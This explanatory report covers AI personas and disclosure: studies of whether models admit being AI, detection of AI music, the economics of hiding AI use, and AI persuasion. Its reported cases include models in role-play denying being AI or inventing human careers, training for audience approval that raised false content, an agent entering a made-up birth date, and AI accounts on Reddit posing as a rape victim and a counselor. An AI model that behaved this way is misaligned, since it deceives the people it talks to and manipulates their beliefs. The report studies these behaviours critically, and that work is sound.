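In one example from OpenAI, a developer tells the model that it is a bot called Fred and must not reveal that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved answer is that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. This misleads the user about which AI it is, but still tells them that it is a bot. OpenAI adds that developers who use its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies. In such cases, the model follows the developer's instructions, and OpenAI relies on punishing the developer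 afterwards.

The company has updated the document twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to either rule in their summaries of these updates, though the August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October version also included a warning that OpenAI's models did not yet fully follow it.

One aim of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is for Claude to be helpful to the people it works with or on behalf of while avoiding deceptive actions. An agent that decided on its own to hide what it was would go against that aim and break OpenAI's rule, which forbids lying unless someone has explicitly asked for it.

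None of this constrains an operator who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run and retrain it. Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal from such a model.

### Asking a model directly

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether they were human or AI. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, combined 20 versions of the question with 35 sets of instructions and ran each combination ten times, producing 7,000 text answers per model. They also asked two of the models the questions aloud, in six different voices.

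| Instructions to the model | Share of text answers disclosing AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models |
| Be Jane, aged 20 | Under 50% for most models |
| Be Jane and never break character | Lower still |
| Be Jane and never say you are AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

In the second row, nobody told the model to hide anything, but giving it a name, a sex and an age cut the rate of disclosure by at least half. Longer instructions, with about 200 words on the character's personality and way of speaking, could lower it further. Operators of AI influencers write this sort of description, so a commercial persona may disclose that it is AI even less often than one with only a name, a sex and an age.

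An answer counted as disclosure only if the model clearly said it was AI, so a rate under 50 percent doesn't mean most answers were lies. Some of the answers that didn't count were evasions, such as one model's remark that the question was "kinda deep for me". Others were flat denials, including one from a model that called itself Sarah and a "completely human friend".

Gausen and colleagues also tried to increase disclosure by beginning the instructions with "Always disclose you are AI when asked." When the rest of the operator's instructions told the model not to say so, it disclosed less than 25 percent of the time. Developers who want a model to disclose even when an operator forbids it would probably have to train it to do so, as the researchers recommend.

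One proposal is that a model should be free to answer "Are you my girlfriend?" in character, but should always answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. This avoids having to guess whether the person is asking sincerely. The drawback is that someone enjoying the illusion will occasionally have it spoiled, but only after asking whether the model is human.

The test was limited to single questions in English, whereas a fan might chat with Mia for weeks before asking. The text results also may not carry over to speech, since GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often when the researchers spoke to it.

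### Experts with invented careers

Fans are more likely to ask a singer how she learned to sing than whether she is human. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested how models answer indirect questions of this kind. Diep gave 16 open-weight models a profession and asked how they had acquired their knowledge, how they reasoned, what their limits were and how they could justify trusting their own reasoning, but never asked whether they were AI. Each model had 50 conversations in each of six conditions, for a total of 19,200 answers.

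| Role | Answers acknowledging AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No role | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some conversations began much worse than the averages suggest. When first asked how it had acquired its expertise, the neurosurgeon acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8 percent of conversations, or about 30 of 800. The financial advisor did so in 35.4 percent. In one conversation, the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. A synthetic musician that answered an interviewer this way would be inventing a biography, even if its operator had never written one.

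The differences between professions are hard to interpret because Diep tested only one description of each. The neurosurgeon was renowned and had 25 years of experience at top medical centers, while the financial advisor was described only as having helped hundreds of clients. The more impressive career may have made models less likely to disclose that they were AI. Disclosure rates also varied widely between models, from 2.8 to 74.2 percent across the four professions, and larger models weren't reliably more likely to disclose.

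These instructions gave the models a human past, so the operator had arguably already told them to lie. Diep tested this in a second experiment, with 12,800 answers, by changing a few words in the instructions for the neurosurgeon persona.

| Change to the instructions | Answers acknowledging AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" in place of "You are" | 12.4% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
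| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

General advice to be honest barely raised the disclosure rate, while explicit permission to disclose nearly tripled it. The models evidently could disclose while keeping the role, and often did when told they could. That looks much more like role-play going too far than a model pursuing its own aim. But permission didn't help every model. Disclosure rose by more than 10 points in 12 of the 16 models, and the changes ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5.

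An operator can therefore use a one-sentence instruction to make a persona largely honest about being an AI or, judging by the last row of Gausen and colleagues' results, almost completely dishonest about it.

Both studies tested models that are now outdated. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Comparable tests of the leading models from late 2026 are hard to find. The newer models may well be more careful, but a good score as plain assistants would not show it, since nearly all the older models passed that test too.

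### When the audience does the training

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when developers train a model to please an audience. Two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies.

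For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Every member of the audience commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. A second version, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments so that it could learn why a message had won.

Let *a* be the product and *m* the winning message with its reasoning. The simpler method minimizes −log P(*m* | *a*), which makes the winner more probable next time. Text feedback adds −log P(*t* | *a*, both messages) for each of the 20 comments *t*. Neither formula measures whether the message is true. The models had instructions to be truthful, but the training rewarded only winning.

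The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50 the trained model scored in head-to-head contests with its untrained version. "False content" means misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other two settings.

| Setting and model | Gain | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
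| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six rows. Some of the inventions were small. One trained model's output described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and another's raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

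The best-known figure from El and Zou's study is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, alongside a 7.5 percent rise in engagement. Those results are for Qwen, whose false posts rose from about 17 to 48 in a thousand. Llama's false posts fell from 78 to 55 in a thousand while its audience grew happier. The other headline pairs are less straightforward than they look. For elections, El and Zou pair Llama's gain of 4.9 with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation that came from Qwen.

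The simulated audience is the main weakness. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average. Real people might also recognize a false claim and respond badly to it. In the only test with human judges, the judges preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the simulated result. So the gain in appeal held with people, at least for product descriptions. Larger models may behave differently.

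Entertainment suits this kind of training because platforms constantly measure attention and pay for it. A video channel gets data on viewing time within hours, whereas a sales agent has to wait for a purchase. Software can use that data without retraining a model. Suppose an agent tests two profiles for Mia, each on 10,000 visitors. The profile labeled "AI singer" gains 300 followers, and the one labeled "singer" gains 330. A program that keeps whichever profile does better will drop the disclosure, even though nobody told it to deceive anyone and it may treat "AI" like any other word in the profile.

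People already do this by hand, as Olivia Moore did when she adjusted Janie's videos in response to comments.

El and Zou didn't test whether their models would hide being AI, and training a model to win attention could discourage hiding it. Neuro-sama's viewers enjoy watching an AI argue with its developer, so a program that learned from their gifts would gain little by making her seem human. A model trained this way would learn to hide being AI only where audiences prefer performers they believe are human.

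### Has an agent ever hidden for money?

The closest recorded example of an AI system hiding what it is comes from Gemini 4 Neon, which entered a made-up birth date on sign-up forms. An AI has no date of birth, so the entry implied that a person was applying, and getting through the form helped the business. But giving a website a false birth date is quite different from posing as human to customers.

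Other agents under pressure to earn money were open about being AI. These include the iLands agents that emailed journalists, though their operator may have arranged this. The vending agents' reported lies were only about their deals.

The lack of a clear case is only moderately reassuring, because an agent that successfully hid that it was an AI would look like any other undisclosed account. Reporters who exposed it would probably assume that a person had decided to conceal this, since a person had in the documented cases. To show that the agent made the decision, someone would need the operator's instructions and a record of what the agent did, ideally with its reasoning.

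## Can audiences tell, and does disclosure cost the operator money?

In quick tests, most people can't reliably pick out AI-generated music. Telling them a song is AI-generated usually makes them like it slightly less. The negative effect seems larger when people see the label before deciding whether to click.

### The 97 percent figure

In November 2025, Deezer announced that 97 percent of people can't tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music. The polling company Ipsos had surveyed 9,000 adults online in eight countries between October 6 and 10. Wendel reported that each person heard two AI-generated tracks and one human-made track, and had to say whether the tracks were fully AI-generated. All three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between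 real and AI-generated music* (2025).

Deezer's announcement doesn't define failure, but it probably means getting at least one of the three tracks wrong, even if the other two are right. If so, 87.5 percent of people who tossed a coin for each track would fail, since only one in eight would get all three right. The Independent describes a different task, picking out the human-made track, at which a third of guessers would succeed.

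On either description, 3 percent is far below what guessing would give, so something led listeners to wrong answers. Perhaps most of them assumed a song was human-made unless something sounded odd. If listeners heard no difference and called each track human 80 percent of the time, about 3 percent would get all three right (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2).

In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), about 80 percent of participants thought a calm human piece was made by AI, and about 77 percent thought the calm AI piece was made by a human. The test included only one human track, so the result may depend a lot on that recording, and a different pair might have fooled far fewer people.

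### More careful tests

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used more songs and a stricter design. The AI songs came from Suno users' posts on Reddit, and the human songs came from a 2019 collection by independent artists. Each participant heard four pairs of one AI song and one human song. Two pairs were random, and the other two matched songs of the same genre that software rated as very similar. The analysis covered 308 people who recognized a famous Beethoven opening, included as an attention check, and knew none of the other songs.

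When listeners named one song in a pair as AI, they were right 53 percent of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance, and 66 percent for similar pairs. Accuracy rose to 75 percent for similar pairs with lyrics. The remaining differences are probably easier to notice when two songs share a style, and participants often mentioned the vocals.

These percentages somewhat overstate listeners' accuracy because they include only the 57 percent of answers that picked one song as AI. In the rest, people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Across all answers, listeners identified the AI song about a third of the time.

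More than ten years of playing an instrument helped listeners identify AI music, as did knowing about AI music services. But when Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 melodies to 71 musically trained people in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, they found only a very small link between who had composed a melody and who the listeners thought had composed it. Short melodies may offer fewer clues than a full song with a singer.

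People also mistake AI images for real photographs and real photographs for AI images. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many of those who saw the real photograph believed it was AI-generated.

Audiences have more time than test participants to spot an AI, and they can talk to each other, so one observant viewer can tell everyone else. Janie's viewers used both advantages to work out that she was AI.

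### The same song with a different label

Labeling a song as AI may hurt it less than people's stated opinions suggest. In the Deezer survey, 40 percent of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports that 88 percent of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract, but within 60 seconds of hearing a song, they rated it just as highly when it was labeled AI as when it was labeled human-made.

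In a fair test, everyone hears the same music, and researchers vary only what listeners believe about it. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (*Perception of AI-Generated Music*, 2025) made 76 instrumental tracks with AI and told some listeners that the tracks were film soundtracks. Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (*Moral echoes*, 2026) played three songs with Norwegian lyrics to 400 people who didn't speak Norwegian, attributing the songs to either a human musician or an AI model. Wu and Holmes (*Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, 2026) labelled piano pieces as human-made or AI-made and asked 300 people whether they had imagined a story while listening.

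| Experiment | Measure | Presented as human | Presented as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | Liking, out of 5 | 3.18 | 2.88 |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | Liking, out of 100 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| Wu and Holmes | Imagined a story | 57% | 50% |
| Wu and Holmes | Engagement with the story, out of 6 | 3.42 | 3.23 |

All the scores except the share who imagined a story fall by roughly 6 to 9 percent. The difference in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 2. The liking scores in the table are for musicians and AI models with a neutral description. Learning that the musician or AI had behaved immorally lowered scores more. For a human musician, the drop was 8.4 points, about twice the estimated drop for being an AI.

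Stammer and colleagues' result is also uncertain. After they adjusted for listeners' personalities and attitudes to AI, the gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points, with a margin of error that just included zero. They conclude that attitudes drive most of the effect, but the margin also included the original 0.30, so a real label effect is still possible. The choice of music generator mattered more, since listeners rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

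A third group in that experiment had to guess whether each track was human or AI. Its average rating was 2.87, almost the same as for tracks labeled AI, so suspicion may hurt an operator as much as disclosure does. Adena and colleagues found something similar with news. People who thought a picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if the picture was a real photograph, and they rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount. However, the study didn't randomly assign these beliefs, so the people who held them may have differed in other ways.

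The effect of an AI label seems to depend on the type of music. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found no label effect in an experiment with electronic dance music. In a later experiment that included pop, the label made people less keen to hear a song again, mainly among pop listeners. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes a similar contrast between electronic and classical music. Listeners may not mind AI composing music that already sounds electronic. But Hedrih (2025), in *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias*, describes a study in Singapore in which pop songs labeled AI got higher ratings for positive emotions such as happiness and awe.

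### From liking to paying

An operator cares less about ratings than about whether people pay, come back and share. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that listeners who weren't told where songs came from preferred the AI-generated ones, but that disclosure lowered what listeners would pay to listen. The University of Dayton researchers found that people who enjoyed AI music were still 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse it, for instance by sharing it. An AI musician could therefore lose repeat plays and recommendations even if nobody disliked the song.

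Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, got a different result with a short story. Among their 654 participants, those who believed AI had written the story rated it lower than those who believed a human had. But both groups spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much money and do as much work to finish it.

Wang, Jung and Bapna (2025), in *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, tested advertisements on over 1.8 million consumers. When the ads disclosed that the influencer was AI, fewer people clicked or watched at least three seconds of video, especially if the persona looked very realistic. A follow-up experiment suggested that people felt let down when the label contradicted what they had assumed. Among consumers who had experience with virtual influencers, realistic personas that disclosed did better than less realistic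 ones.

The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes another field test, in which ads with an AI label got about 31.5 percent fewer clicks than unlabeled human-made ones. The ads also differed in other ways, so the label may not account for the whole difference.

An AI label may put people off more when they are deciding whether to click, and have little else to go on, than when they are halfway through a story and already know whether they want to finish it. If so, disclosure would cost the operator most in advertising and in winning new followers, and less with an established audience.

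The Velvet Sundown had about a million monthly listeners around the time its operators admitted that the music was AI-generated. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) gives the band over 850,000, though that figure may predate the admission. The band evidently didn't lose its whole audience at once, but a monthly count includes people who played one song out of curiosity after reading the news, so it can't show how many of the original listeners stayed. These new listeners may have hidden a loss of the kind the experiments found.

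### Comments on virtual and human influencers

*Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) compared 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers and three human ones, using software to classify the comments. The study paired each virtual influencer with a human who covered similar subjects and had a similar number of subscribers. It matched Lil Miquela, for example, with Samantha Nicole, a fashion and lifestyle creator.

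| Comments | Virtual influencers | Human influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Negative | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| About artificial identity | 18.4% | 0.5% |

Virtual influencers received nearly twice the share of negative comments that human influencers did, but two-thirds of the comments they received were positive. Part of the gap comes from comments about whether the influencer is real, about a quarter of which were negative. Excluding all comments on that subject reduces the gap in negative comments from 5.8 percentage points to about 3.

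Chaudhry and colleagues stress that these are associations. With only three pairs, differences in the videos or the audiences could explain the results. The study also doesn't compare influencers who disclose that they are virtual with ones who don't, and some viewers may not know either way. *Sponsorship disclosure in virtual influencer marketing* analyzed 48,147 comments and found that users were confused about a virtual influencer's identity.

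### When hiding pays

Whether an operator gains by hiding its use of AI depends on the cost of a label, the chance of getting caught and the consequences. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) build an economic model of these factors on a platform that requires creators to disclose AI use.

In the model, a human-made video has a value of 1 to viewers and costs *c* to make. An AI-generated one has a value of *v* and costs only a fraction *δ* of *c*. The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue. If viewers see an AI label, they value the video at a fraction *f* of what it would otherwise be worth, and *f* differs from one creator's audience to another. The platform catches undisclosed AI with probability *β*. It then labels the video and charges a penalty *p*, and viewers' distrust reduces the value further, to a fraction *k*. The creator's expected profit is:

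- **Without AI:** (1 − *r*) − *c*
- **AI, disclosed:** (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*
- **AI, hidden:** (1 − *r*)[(1 − *β*)*v* + *β*(*fkv* − *p*)] − *δc*

This example is illustrative and not based on any real creator. A video without an AI label brings in $1,000, whether a human or AI made it. It costs $500 to make by hand and $100 with AI. The platform keeps 30 percent of the revenue. It also catches 60 percent of hidden AI videos, and distrust lowers a caught video's value by a further 20 percent. The last column adds a penalty that costs the creator $210.

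| Value left after a label | Without AI | AI, disclosed | AI, hidden | AI, hidden, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | $40 | $247 | $121 |
| 50% | $200 | $250 | $348 | $222 |
| 90% | $200 | $530 | $482 | $356 |

In the middle row, a creator who hides the use of AI makes $600 if not caught and $180 if caught. In the second case, the label halves the $1,000 in revenue to $500, distrust reduces that to $400, the platform's share leaves $280, and production costs $100. Weighted by the chance of getting caught, the average is $348, which is more than the $250 from disclosing.

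The penalty changes the creator's best choice in two rows. The creator now does best by going back to making videos by hand for the least tolerant audience and by disclosing to the middle one. In the bottom row, disclosure was already the best choice because the label costs too little to make hiding worth the risk.

Without a penalty, hiding AI use earns more than disclosing it when the detection rate *β* is less than (1 − *f*)/(1 − *fk*). Production costs don't affect this threshold, because AI costs the same whether or not the creator discloses it. If a label reduces revenue by 10 percent, roughly what the liking experiments suggest, hiding pays only if the platform catches less than 36 percent of hidden AI. If a label reduces revenue by 31.5 percent, as in the advertising test, hiding pays up to a detection rate of about 70 percent. TikTok labeled 8 of Janie's 20 videos, or 40 percent,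 which is between these two thresholds.

The calculation depends heavily on distrust. If viewers don't punish a creator for having hidden AI, *k* is 1 and, unless there is a penalty, hiding AI is always more profitable than disclosing it, because a creator who is caught only ends up with the same label as one who disclosed. Janie's labels had no visible effect on views, and The Velvet Sundown gained publicity from being exposed. Distrust probably matters even less to an operator who can abandon an account and open another.

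### When a disclosure rule backfires

Wu and colleagues also compare a disclosure rule with having the platform label whatever AI it detects. They use "optimal" to mean most profitable for the platform, which isn't necessarily best for viewers.

The model assumes that creators' audiences are spread evenly from those who would find a labeled video worthless to those who wouldn't mind at all. Under that assumption and with the numbers above, a rule backed by the $210 penalty raises the platform's average income from $218 to $251 per video and lowers creators' average profit from $390 to $314. The platform gains because creators with intolerant audiences go back to making videos by hand, and those videos bring in the full $1,000. The platform shares in that revenue but doesn't pay the extra production costs.

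The rule stops being profitable for the platform once AI videos become much better than human ones, because labels then take too much value off its best material. In this example, that happens when an unlabeled AI video is worth about 1.3 times a handmade one. If the platform keeps the rule anyway, its most profitable penalty falls to zero when an AI video is worth about 1.5 times a handmade one. When an AI video is worth less than about 43 percent of a handmade one, nobody uses AI and the rule makes no difference.

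A disclosure rule always reduces the amount of unlabeled AI material that viewers see. By discouraging AI use, it raises average quality when AI videos are worse than human ones and can lower it when they are better.

Wu and colleagues leave out a burden on honest creators. The detector in their model wrongly flags some human-made videos, but they assume that an appeal always corrects the mistake and costs nothing. If the detector were right only 60 percent of the time, 40 percent of human creators would have to appeal.

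## Can an entertainment audience be turned to persuasion?

Entertainment can shift what people believe, though usually only slightly, and AI models can change minds in conversation. To use an AI performer for politics, an operator would need to combine these effects, so that fans believed a claim because a performer they took for human had made it. The fictional Omega Team relied on this when it used its news channels to persuade viewers. The real cases have figures for views and followers, but none for changed beliefs.

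### Stories and familiar faces

A story can persuade people by absorbing them. Imagining the scene and caring about the characters leaves them less attention for arguing with what the story implies. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested this in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), using a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs afterwards matched the story. Absorbed readers also marked fewer passages when asked to mark those that seemed false. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made little difference.

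In one of the experiments, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed in the story, and those readers' beliefs matched it less. This is evidence against the possibility that absorbed readers had just agreed with the story to begin with.

Stories have a small persuasive effect on average. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis of dozens of experiments found a correlation of 0.17 between being given a story and holding the beliefs it favored, and of 0.19 for attitudes. At that size, if we compared a random person who was given the story with a random person who wasn't, the first would hold the more favorable view about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the story had no effect.

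A parasocial relationship could help a performer persuade fans by making the performer more credible. Fans may treat a favorite host's opinion like a friend's and may not notice that anyone is trying to persuade them. Much of the evidence comes from surveys in which people who feel closer to a performer also trust the performer's recommendations more. These surveys can't show whether the closeness or the trust came first, and people probably grow fond of performers they already agree with.

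The evidence from elections is stronger. Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that an endorsement from the television host Oprah Winfrey brought Barack Obama about a million extra votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They compared places where her magazine and book club choices sold well with places where they didn't, so they measured her popularity, not how close any voter felt to her.

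The nearest real parallel to the Omega Team's plan is Silvio Berlusconi's television network in Italy, which reached some towns years before others and at first showed only entertainment. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, found that towns that got the network early later gave his party about one percentage point more of the vote. However, the researchers suspect that years of light entertainment made viewers less civic-minded and more open to populism, which is different from viewers trusting a presenter.

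All of this evidence comes from human writers and performers. The advertising experiments on virtual influencers measured clicks and viewing time, which are poor measures of belief.

### AI accounts on a debate forum

The best-known test of undisclosed AI persuasion took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates without telling anyone. They summarized the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

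The process was largely automatic:

1. A model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also got the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the third condition, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
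3. The models wrote 16 replies, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the comment for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes.

| Author of the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% |
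| AI, trained on past comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |

The AI comments did three to six times better than the human ones. The intervals for the generic and personalized comments overlap almost completely, so personal details added almost nothing.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those later deleted, leaving 478. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI success rate would fall to between 4 and 8 percent, still above the human rate. The human figure also averages over everyone who commented, including people who typed a quick objection, whereas each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates. The forum's best human debaters did about as well as the AI. A delta is a public concession on a forum where people go to have their views challenged, and the researchers' summary doesn't report whether anyone still held the new view a week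 later.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the forum's moderators found AI accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. After Reddit let the moderators release the comments, Jaidka and Ahmed used another AI model to classify all 1,532 in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). About 43 percent claimed a false identity. Nearly 65 percent appealed to personal experience and 75 percent to outside sources such as laws or studies, while most human comments on the forum make no claim to authority.

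These lies might explain the AI's success, but Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test whether comments claiming a false identity earned more deltas. The archive also doesn't record which model wrote which comment.

The models may have made up the accounts' false identities, since the researchers' outline of the process has no step that assigns one. But the researchers chose not to disclose that they were using AI and, according to Jaidka and Ahmed, had told the models not to prioritize ethics. They also read every comment before it was posted, so they approved the trauma counselor even if a model invented her.

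### Why the Zurich results were never formally published

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Critics mainly objected that nobody had agreed to take part. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people.

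The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also pointed out that the posters had asked for opposing arguments. That is a reasonable defense of the arguments, but the posters hadn't asked for invented testimony from a fake rape victim.

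The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit's top lawyer then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that, according to a university spokesperson, the researchers themselves decided not to publish. The results have therefore not been peer reviewed.

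### Larger experiments with willing participants

Two much larger projects appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that chatbots often outperformed television advertisements by giving people many facts, some of them invented, rather than by tailoring arguments to each person.

The *Nature* experiments tested chatbots on voters who knew they were talking to an AI, before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of ads tested in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

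In a *Science* paper, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversing with a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a short message written by the same model, and roughly 40 percent of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors its arguments to the individual. In an earlier trial that Jaidka and Ahmed cite, 820 people took part in online debates. Those who faced GPT-4 with access to their personal details had 81.7 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who faced a human. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was not statistically significant. Argyle et al. (2025) ran two experiments, on immigration and on schools, in which the AI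 always argued against the participant's view (described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, 2026). The AI changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor conversation worked much better than one generic message.

Most of the evidence, including the Zurich experiment, now suggests that tailoring a message to its reader makes it little more persuasive. Whether conversation makes it more persuasive is less settled, because Argyle's and Hackenburg's teams got different results.

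These experiments apply to some AI performers more than others. A song has little room for facts, so a synthetic band would have trouble persuading people the way these chatbots did. An automated news channel can fill a script with claims, and an AI influencer who answers private messages can hold long conversations with fans. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, usually for several minutes, while someone who follows an AI influencer for beach photographs may not stay for a discussion of immigration.

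### What happens when people know it's AI

An AI label can reduce clicks on an advertisement, but it may not make an argument less persuasive to people who read it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

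People judge an argument's quality partly by who wrote it. Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling found that AI-written political arguments did at least as well as human ones, but that judges preferred the human ones once they knew who had written each. A person can apparently rate an argument lower because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

The result for policy messages doesn't necessarily apply to every AI performer. An argument about college athletes is equally persuasive whoever makes it, but when a persona says she is a nurse who has seen patients die for lack of insurance, her supposed experience is the evidence, and an AI label would undermine it. Labels could also end a parasocial relationship or prevent one from forming, which an experiment with a single message can't detect.

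### Real actors, AI-written outrage

Some political video companies use human presenters instead of the usual AI-generated ones. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, described a network of YouTube channels whose presenters read scripts that appeared to be written by AI or with its help. "William", a middle-aged man at a kitchen table, was an actor who had advertised massage cream and a meat thermometer. "Omar", supposedly based in New York, was a freelance spokesperson in Pennsylvania.

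Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, had noticed that channels under different names used the same music and phrases. Seven of them used the phrase "the part that should stop you cold". Because the videos showed real faces, YouTube was less likely to label them as AI. Tani linked the network to Caleb Chan, a recent University of Chicago graduate whose company, Virelox, advertised for presenters at $26 a video.

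The network had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments. Most videos attacked Democratic politicians, often under false headlines. One title said that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking over hotel closures, but the video said the opposite. According to the company's internal figures, one channel's audience was 85 percent American, 80 percent male and 80 percent over 55.

The payment explains much of the appeal. Kapwing's estimates for AI-made YouTube channels imply a rate of $2 per thousand views. At that rate, a video needs 13,000 views to cover a $26 fee, and one of William's videos, which got 474,000, would bring in about $950. A channel probably earns a higher rate from American viewers, but editing also costs money.

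Chan's motives are disputed. After YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam, he presented himself as an ideological figure who exposed "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). Chan said the company took no money from campaigns or for political sponsorship, employed human writers, and used no AI-generated presenters.

The channels featuring "Felmon", one of the network's presenters, suggest that money mattered more than ideology. His first channel attacked Trump until its views declined and it stopped posting. A few weeks later, the same man appeared on a pro-Trump channel, attacking Democrats. A company driven by ideology would probably not have wanted both channels, though Chan denied any connection to the pro-Trump one.

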